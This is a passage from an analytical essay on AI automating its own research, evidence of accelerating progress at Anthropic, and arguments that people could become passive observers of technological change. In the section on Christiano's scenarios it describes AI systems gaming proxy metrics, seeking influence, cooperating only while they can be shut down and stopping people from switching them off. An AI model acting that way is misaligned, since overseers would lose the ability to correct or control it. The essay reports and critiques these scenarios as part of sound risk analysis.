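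*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily AI companies substitute researchers for computing power when the relative cost of the two changes. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, researchers and computing power are substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. A second model assumes that useful experiments have to be larger when the leading AI systems are larger. In that model the two are complements, and adding researchers without computers would achieve little. Four companies over ten years do not provide enough data to choose between the models.

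Training takes time too. 董 reports that a single run for a leading model can last three months or more. At that rate a company could train at most four generations a year, one after another, however many AI researchers it had. Forethought replies that better algorithms also make training and experiments more efficient, so runs could get shorter as the software improved. That is true, but companies have often used such savings to train a more capable model instead of finishing sooner, so they would have to choose speed for runs to get shorter. Data may also run short. High-quality text and other natural material may no longer meet demand after 2028, and nobody yet knows how far AI-generated material can fill the gap.

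Jones argues more generally that if a process needs all of its tasks, the ones that remain slow (the "weak links") limit the whole process, however fast the others become. If a share s of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the process runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If AI did 26% of AI research instantly and changed nothing else, research would run only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

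By the same formula, a process runs twice as fast when 50% of it is automated, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few slow tasks. A company could therefore automate half of its research without any dramatic effect and still be close to one. But if a single important task stays slow, such as waiting for a training run, the dramatic speedup never happens.

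### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how much of its work AI does. It estimates that its model Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which can classify a huge amount of work. But the models may misjudge what counts as leading, and they are rating work done by models like them. The estimate is also a poor measure of the work's importance. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the research, people could keep leading the rest for much longer than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests.

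Figures for code are easier to produce, because a company can record who or what wrote each contribution. Stan reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If writing code were the limit on progress, and AI wrote its share almost instantly, we would expect AI to be improving about five times as fast as at the start of 2025.

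Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied their progress from inside the company between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. The evaluators interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. They estimated that since October 2025 scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

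Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Still, the result counts against Naam's September claim that there were no signs of acceleration. It also surprised some people who expect AI to progress quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

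If progress has doubled, AI may be multiplying researchers' labour by far more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the company runs no more experiments than it otherwise would have, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra estimates that labour must increase roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a benefit of about twelvefold.

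The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it seems. METR (2026) had itself criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic in May, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before for all the work to go ten times faster. That is possible, because AI also helps with work that people still lead. Otherwise the tenfold estimate is too high, or the 26% leaves out a lot of what AI contributes.

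By either measure, people have not yet handed the central part of the job to machines. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This matters more for the last-invention claim than the speed-up does, because a tool that makes an inventor ten times as productive does not replace the inventor.

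More figures from inside the companies may not produce agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that experts at a CSET workshop on automating AI research held different views and started from different assumptions. Someone who thinks experiments are the real limit can accept that AI led 26% of the work and still expect progress to level off, while someone who thinks r is well above 1 will see the same figure as the beginning of an explosion. CSET also complains that nearly all of the evidence comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require more disclosure. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* sensibly distinguishes between rapid progress towards full automation, for which it finds empirical support, and how far automation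 would accelerate AI, which it finds is much less understood.

### Laboratories, factories and medicine

AI research is unusually easy for AI to take over because the materials are digital, a program can run as soon as it is written, and test scores show whether a change has helped. Mathematics has similar advantages, which is one reason AI has produced so many proofs. Most inventions lack these advantages because someone has to build a physical object and test it.

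Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The company spent nearly all of the eleven months in between on testing and manufacturing, so a machine that had designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. 董 reports an argument from Chan and colleagues that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and inject them one at a time.

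Robots can do some of the physical work. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. AI chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had handled the powders well enough, and the main problem was identifying what they had made. In AI research, a test score often checks the result automatically. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023 and may now make fewer such mistakes, but they still need measurements good enough to reveal them.

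MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very rapid technological progress once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They argue that the world could then make a century's worth of progress in a decade, even if AI never improves itself and companies stop adding computers. The extra progress would come from the quantity of research labour. Much technology had to wait for somebody to think of it, and a vast number of AI researchers would have many ideas at once.

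The Covid vaccine is at most partial evidence against them, because it worked, while about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better design raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. Jones's arithmetic leaves this out because it assumes that improving one task doesn't reduce the work in the others. How much AI can help this way depends on why drugs fail. Better reasoning could prevent failures that are predictable from existing knowledge, but the others can only be found by testing the drug in patients.

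Economists have modelled when such gains would become self-reinforcing across the whole economy. In a column about their model, World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they conclude that this depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in AI and computing hardware, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. A country could automate nearly all of its AI research and still grow slowly if people continued to do most of the work in its hospitals and on its building sites.

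These limits mostly concern speed, but the last-invention claim is about who does the inventing. Under the American patent rule, neither the nurse who gives the injections in a drug trial nor the technician who runs the tests is an inventor. If AI conceived every new drug and people spent ten years testing each one, invention in medicine would have passed to machines, although clinical trials would still limit how fast new drugs arrived. People would keep a real part in inventing only where the testing gave them ideas.

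## How people could become observers of change

Even if machines took over all inventing, people could still stop technological change, or direct it by choosing what the machines work on and how the results are used. They would become passive observers only if they also lost both of those powers.

### Making, directing and stopping

The owner of a battery company may know no chemistry and still choose its projects, set their budgets and cancel them. By delegating the chemistry, she gains more influence over batteries than she would have as a chemist. If she replaced the chemists with an AI system but kept making those decisions, she would be no more passive than before. She would become passive if she approved whatever the system proposed because neither she nor anyone she trusted could judge the proposals.

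A patient under anaesthetic cannot perform, direct or stop the operation, but agreed to it beforehand and can refuse the next one. Refusing ends the treatment for that patient, while the procedure stays in use everywhere else. With many technologies, opting out achieves even less. For example, someone who refuses to own a car still lives in a town designed around cars.

Voters acting together can sometimes stop a change for everybody, but a single vote almost never decides a national election. Anyone who claims that "people" will become passive therefore has to specify which people. If AI let a few hundred company directors and officials decide the course of all technology, nearly everyone would be a passive observer, even though humanity as a whole would not be.

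A chess fan watching two engines play each other has no influence on the game. The fan is about as passive as anyone can be, but this does no harm because nothing else in the fan's life depends on the result.

To be able to stop something, people also need a tolerable alternative. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule its operations and dismisses everyone who knew how to schedule them. The managers still have the right to switch the system off, but doing so would close the operating theatres. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to prevent them from trying.

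### Recipients instead of agents

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), argues that AI could make people passive without being superintelligent. He distinguishes moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can suffer or benefit and to whom others have duties. A baby is a patient and not yet an agent, while most adults are both. Danaher accepts that robots can't take away adults' status as agents, but he worries that people will exercise their agency less and less. He compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without use.

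He argues that current trends in robotics and AI will probably suppress moral agency, and that anything suppressing it threatens some of the basic values of liberal societies. To support the second claim, he points out that liberal states treat people's capacity to run their own lives as a reason not to coerce them, and that much of moral progress, such as the recognition of slaves and women, consisted of accepting that other people were agents too.

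The claim about trends is harder to defend. If AI took over only driving, people would have more time to be active elsewhere, so Danaher has to argue that AI will also displace them from those other activities. He begins with work, through which people support their families and develop virtues. A basic income would replace their wages, but he considers it partly "agency-denying", since they would receive money without producing anything. They might turn to politics, but governments already use algorithms to look for tax cheats and benefit fraud. An official who refuses somebody welfare on an algorithm's recommendation, without understanding the reasons or being able to question them, is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". Private life remains, but people already let software match them with partners and schedule their exercise.

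These cases are not equally strong. Danaher concedes that many jobs are miserable and leave people little agency. A warehouse worker who follows a scanner's instructions all day might well direct more of their own life on a basic income. Someone who lets an app pick a date still decides whether to have a second one. The official is his best example, because a person can keep the authority to decide but stop using it in practice. Even so, a government could require algorithms to provide reasons for their results and give officials time to check them.

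In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* (2020), Berman Chan objects that Danaher needs to support two assumptions. One is that AI will otherwise be friendly, since people killed by machines could not be passive recipients. The other is that most people will give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI. Danaher admits that his tone is fatalistic and hopes his argument will prove a "self-undermining prophecy". But he thinks people will find it hard to resist the profit motive, the demand for efficient government and their own psychological biases.

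*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how often people hand personal decisions to AI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision that depended on the user's own values. Relying on AI did not count by itself. A sailor who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still see the situation accurately and act on it. Deferring to an expert did not count either, unless it led people away from their own values.

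The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, users asked for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and returned for more over 50 to 100 exchanges. The researchers found signs that a user had actually done something against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, and some of these users later wrote that "it wasn't me".

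These rates are low, which counts against any claim that most users had already surrendered their private lives to AI by the end of 2025. They are probably underestimates, though, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude about it. Two findings support Danaher's view. Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average, so people may like the kind of reliance that Chan doubts they will succumb to. And in a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

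The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. It is also about individuals, so the transcripts would not show whether people had any say in how AI was changing the economy. Everyone could have no say in that and still fully control their own messages and friendships.

### Losing the skill

Danaher is concerned with abilities that people stop using. Other writers expect people to lose the abilities altogether, which they call enfeeblement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew and passing it on, because civilisation would otherwise have stopped working. If machines could run everything, that practical reason for learning would disappear. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022),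 add that organisations may hand control to machines just to keep up with competitors, and that people displaced from an industry may then find it hard to get back in.

Enfeeblement mainly threatens the ability to stop a change, since people who can't do a job themselves have to keep the machine that does it running. Russell's version would take generations, because most people keep what they learned when young. A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that some skills could fade much faster. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics started using AI to point out growths. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

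The doctors may well have got used to the AI's prompts and begun looking less carefully. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also below the earlier figure. AI usually raises detection in trials, so something else had probably changed as well. Even if lost skill explains the whole fall, the study covers one visual task over a few months. The doctors still decided whom to treat and how, and their hospitals could have scheduled regular sessions without AI.

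Professional Go players improved after machines overtook them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

The rules of Go probably explain much of the difference. A player can study with AI at home but has to play matches without it, whereas the AI in the clinics helped during the examination. Go can keep this rule because its audience wants to watch people, while hospital patients mostly want the right diagnosis, whoever makes it. So better machines don't automatically enfeeble people, but the conditions that protected Go players will be rare wherever customers pay for results. The players also show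 that people can gain skill while losing influence, because they became better at a game in which many of the best new ideas came from machines.

### Authority without control

People could keep all their skills and still lose control of the institutions they nominally run. Christiano describes how this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019), starting with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because no quick test shows whether the help was good.

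Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to help people much more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't. Companies and governments will use it to pursue stand-ins for what they want, such as profit in place of value to customers, or fewer complaints in place of less crime. These stand-ins will work for a while, until the AI systems find ways to improve the numbers without helping people. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures or intimidating people who complain.

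At first, people notice when a measure fails and choose a better one. But as the systems become more complicated, people can no longer do this unaided, so they use AI for the repairs too, and judge the repairs by another measure. Eventually, millions of AI systems working towards the old targets oppose reformers. Investors still own shares and politicians still hold office, but neither can get what they want by giving instructions.

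Schools already have a smaller version of this problem. Those that depend on exam results teach to the exam, and parents, inspectors and newspapers complain until somebody changes it. Christiano's story depends on such corrections falling permanently behind. His reason is that human reasoning will get weaker relative to AI, but he gives no evidence of how quickly this would happen. He is also describing what would follow if people failed to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. If developers could build AI that helped with goals nobody can measure, Bob could ask it for honest advice about Alice.

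The second half of the post describes some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while people can still shut them down, then stop cooperating once people can't. Christiano imagines a general who issues an order and finds that the army ignores it. Unlike the account of bad measurements, this part depends on AI systems having aims of their own.

### Institutions that no longer need people

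*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how people could lose influence without any machine trying to take it. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want. This is partly because people vote, shop, strike and protest. According to the paper, the more important reason, and the easier one to overlook, is that these systems have always needed human work to run.

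Most consumers have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their labour. American consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Rulers who wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even cultures depend on people, because a set of beliefs that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them.

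Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes institutions' need for people. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Wages shrink as a share of income, so markets respond less to what ordinary people want. Governments collect taxes from AI profits instead of salaries, and machines replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, since companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

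The state could tax AI and share out the proceeds. One objection is that citizens would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them.

People could become observers of change while remaining comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of influence falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment alone would make people passive observers if their remaining influence were too small to direct or stop anything.

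Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. A state that no longer needs its citizens' money may therefore keep the institutions it already has. But even the richest oil state needs human police officers and clerks, so oil states don't show what happens when a government needs nobody.

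Kulveit and colleagues also predict that people will stop investing in skills because they expect AI to replace them, even before it fully has. Mathematics may be an early case. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of results, so the mood may have worsened since.

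The survey recorded expectations, and some of these people will stay. Mathematicians who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. More importantly, a profession can lose jobs without losing its purpose. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes threats to mathematicians' careers from threats to what they do for everyone else, such as insisting on proof. AI could reduce the number of university posts while making that insistence more valuable, or it could leave the posts in place but make the work meaningless.

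Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, shows that the effect depends heavily on who is using the AI. At this stage of his career he finds it "a fantastic tool", and has used it to prove new theorems and write software. He also wants mathematicians to decide what needs protecting before AI destroys it. An established professor who uses AI can still choose the problems, which is the part of the work that a doctoral student was hoping to earn.

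### Influence that does not depend on work

Several critics accept that AI may end most human work but deny that people would also lose their influence. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them at more than 50%. He can see how most citizens might lose power to a small number of owners and officials, but not how those few would lose it too if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which developers solve the technical problem of aligning AI but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

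This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control. It is much less reassuring for ordinary people, who would be passive observers whether a machine or a billionaire was in charge.

Owning something also matters less if the owner cannot tell what the managers are doing, or if nobody enforces the property right. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King has no say in what it collects. But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war, executed one king and later drove out another. People with a lot to lose usually resist, which makes it harder to believe that everyone would lose control peacefully and at once.

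Votes also give people influence that does not depend on their labour. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Courts also enforce the rights of children and of people too ill to work. But all these groups live in countries that still need other people's labour, so their situation can't show how well votes and rights would protect people if nobody's labour were needed.

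In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out politics. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people respond to what they think is coming, as depositors do when they hear that a bank may fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore produce mass movements, bans or conflict long before machines could replace everyone.

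People have often resisted new technology, as Jedlička points out. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance, but argue that competition will displace those who resist. The two sides disagree about whether opponents of AI could coordinate across companies and countries, and past resistance movements do not settle that. Davidson is fairly optimistic about coordination because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to respond as they learn more about it. But they would have to respond before they lost the means to do so.

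Other critics are willing to accept passivity. Davidson suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are selfish and often incompetent. He compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old. In a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, said that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution and that people generally don't regard this as bad. The comparison is imperfect, because the aristocrats lost influence to other people. Whether it would be good for people to become passive observers is also a separate question from whether they will.

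Economists have a different reason to doubt that AI will leave people with nothing to do. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a company can profit from employing someone who is worse at everything, as long as the better worker's time is scarce. Suppose a company can use an hour of computing time either to earn $1,000 designing engines or to write 20 legal letters. Each letter the AI writes then costs the company $50 in lost earnings from engine design. A person who writes two letters an hour is ten times slower, but the company still gains by paying that person anything less than $100 an hour.

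The number depends on computers staying scarce. If they became so plentiful that an extra hour of engine design earned only $10, a letter would cost 50 cents of computing time, and the company would pay the person at most $1 an hour. Comparative advantage means people would probably have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Having a job also doesn't mean directing anything, since the person writing the letters has no more say over the engines than before.

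### Supervising the machines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep a much larger role. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and under human control. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. As it spreads, they expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and limiting what they can access.

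Radiology has so far gone roughly as they would expect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. This is good evidence that a hospital can adopt a lot of AI without dismissing its specialists. It is weaker evidence about general AI, because a model that finds one kind of abnormality leaves most of a radiologist's job undone. Software companies have moved far more quickly, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code.

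If people eventually had nothing left to supervise, slow adoption would only postpone the problem. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes the inference that AI resembles earlier technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would be left for people to do. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is not obvious where they would move next. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people would control AI, but according to the post, they expect AI to take over most of the decisions of even a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. If so, the executive's control might come to resemble that of Danaher's rubber-stamping official.

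In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested what happens to people whose job is to watch a machine make decisions. They gave participants a series of car navigation problems. One group solved the problems alone, another only watched an expert system (a program that follows rules drawn from human experts) make the decisions, and three others shared the work with the system in different ways. Then the system failed, and everyone had to work without it.

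The people who had only been watching took longer to decide than those who had worked alone. They noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the decision. People who had shared the decisions with the system did better than those who had only monitored it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the watchers had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving information.

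The experiment identifies a weakness in the idea that people will stay in charge by supervising, but a short laboratory task cannot show what would happen to a society over decades. The participants had no power to lose, and a country has many people who can check one another's work. How serious the weakness is depends partly on how companies and regulators divide the work. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was worried that they were losing the ability to take over from the autopilot.

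## Why people miss changes around them

People who neither make nor direct a change can still notice it, as the watchers in Endsley and Kiris's experiment did. So the claim that people would miss much of what machines changed needs separate evidence. Most of the relevant research is about photographs, fish, weather and epidemics, and it is unclear how far it applies to technology.

People may miss a change because it is too slow to see, too fast to follow, out of sight, or so familiar that it no longer stands out. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, two photographs of a street taken ten years apart will reveal a slow change to it, but not a change happening inside a locked building.

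### Too slow to see

When something in view changes suddenly, the flicker usually draws the eye. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large, visible change, and psychologists first produced it by hiding the flicker behind a blink, a film cut or a blank screen. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested whether people would also miss gradual changes with nothing hiding them. They made pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as whether a house had a chimney, and turned each pair into a 12-second film in which the first picture dissolved smoothly into the second. Participants knew that something would change, watched the whole film, and then clicked where they thought the change had happened.

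People who watched the slow films found 64% of the objects that appeared or disappeared, and 31% of the colour changes. Another group, who saw the pictures swapped instantly, found 97% and 92%. Some of the first group's correct answers were probably luck, because people who saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what would change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

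Oddly, an interruption could help people notice changes. When a blank screen separated two still pictures for a quarter of a second, participants found 41% of the colour changes, ten percentage points more than in the films. Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching the films did not try to memorise the picture because they trusted any visible change to catch their eye. One volunteer in a pilot study realised that memorising it would help. She studied the start of each film, shut her eyes until the end, and then compared what she saw with what she remembered.

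The participants were looking for a change, which people going about their lives mostly aren't, so people could be worse at noticing changes outside the study. But the participants had only twelve seconds and a single viewing, while someone who at first misses a block of flats going up has months to notice it, and a neighbour will probably mention it.

Real frogs leave slowly heated water, although the popular image of this failure is a frog that stays in until it boils. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that intact frogs tried to get out as the water warmed, while frogs whose brains he had removed stayed. A few later experimenters claimed otherwise, but Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians tolerate heat, dismissed the legend as completely wrong. The story also doesn't distinguish between failing to feel the water getting warmer and feeling it but getting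 used to it.

### Too fast to follow

People notice most fast changes easily, but they have trouble when several things happen at once or when they have to judge how much has changed.

In *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) spattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over a photograph, like mud on a windscreen, just as they changed something large in the picture. The shapes did not cover the change, but people could still miss it because the shapes drew their attention away. If a dozen technologies changed in the same month, the most eye-catching might similarly distract people from the most important. The analogy is limited, because news stays available much longer than a splash on a screen.

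People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage each period. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested students in Switzerland in March 2020, while the country's schools and most of its shops were closed because of Covid-19. They asked the students how many cases of a disease a country would have in 30 days if it had 974 now and the number grew by 26% a day.

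The answer is 974 × 1.26<sup>30</sup>, or about a million. Adding the first day's increase of 253 cases thirty times gives about 8,600. The median guess was 15,000, far closer to this straight-line estimate than to the right answer. That guess would be correct if the disease grew by about 9.5% a day.

Someone who predicted 15,000 coronavirus cases would still notice a million, so asking about past growth is a better test of what people notice. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They knew that cases were rising but missed how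 sharply the rise was speeding up, even though the epidemic was dominating the news.

### Out of sight

Some changes are impossible to see, hear or feel. By 1984, for example, the ozone layer over Antarctica had lost roughly a third of its springtime thickness in about a decade. Three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey announced the loss in 1985, using readings from an instrument on the ground. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but the processing software flagged such low values as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British results came out. Noticing such a change therefore requires both the right instrument and someone who believes its readings.

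People may also hide a change deliberately. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Drivers could not tell, and the cars passed regulators' standard tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

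Better eyesight or memory would not have helped in either case. People notice hidden changes only if somebody has access, measures the right thing and tells them. But cases like these cannot show how often hidden changes escape detection, because undiscovered changes are not recorded.

### So familiar that it no longer stands out

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. Stocks are lower when the next generation starts, and it treats that lower level as normal. Scientists can therefore record every decline during their careers and still miss most of the total. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. His evidence was anecdotal. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting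 tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, where hardly anyone would have expected to find one by 1995.

Sarah Papworth and colleagues later pointed out that two kinds of forgetting could produce this result. In generational amnesia, young people never learn what things were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people forget what they once saw. Most tests look for the generational kind by asking people of different ages about the same place.

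*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 such studies from 30 countries. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people had higher baselines, meaning they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. Another 13 measures were unclear. The pattern was strongest for natural resources, mostly fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures.

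The count is less conclusive than it seems, because a tiny difference between age groups counted as much as a huge one, and researchers who found no difference may never have published. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, who observe nature as part of their work. The older participants might also have exaggerated how good things used to be, although Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to explain much, since nearly all the places had in fact deteriorated. None of the studies followed the same people over time, so they provide very little evidence about personal amnesia.

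Social media posts give a better idea of how quickly individuals get used to a change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify tweets about the weather, and compared each county's temperature in each week of the year with its 1981–1990 average for that week. They then estimated how the number of weather tweets depended on the current temperature and those of the previous 15 years, after allowing for rain, cloud, humidity, the season and the number of Twitter users.

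People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in cold places and seasons, or unusually hot when it was already hot and humid. But in counties that had been 3°C colder than the old average for more than five years in a row, that cold no longer drew extra comment. The estimates imply that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

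Such a baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C every year, and its residents compare each year with the weather four years before. After 80 years the place will be 4°C warmer, but each year will have seemed only 0.2°C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions, and found that an average of 26% of years this century would seem cooler than expected.

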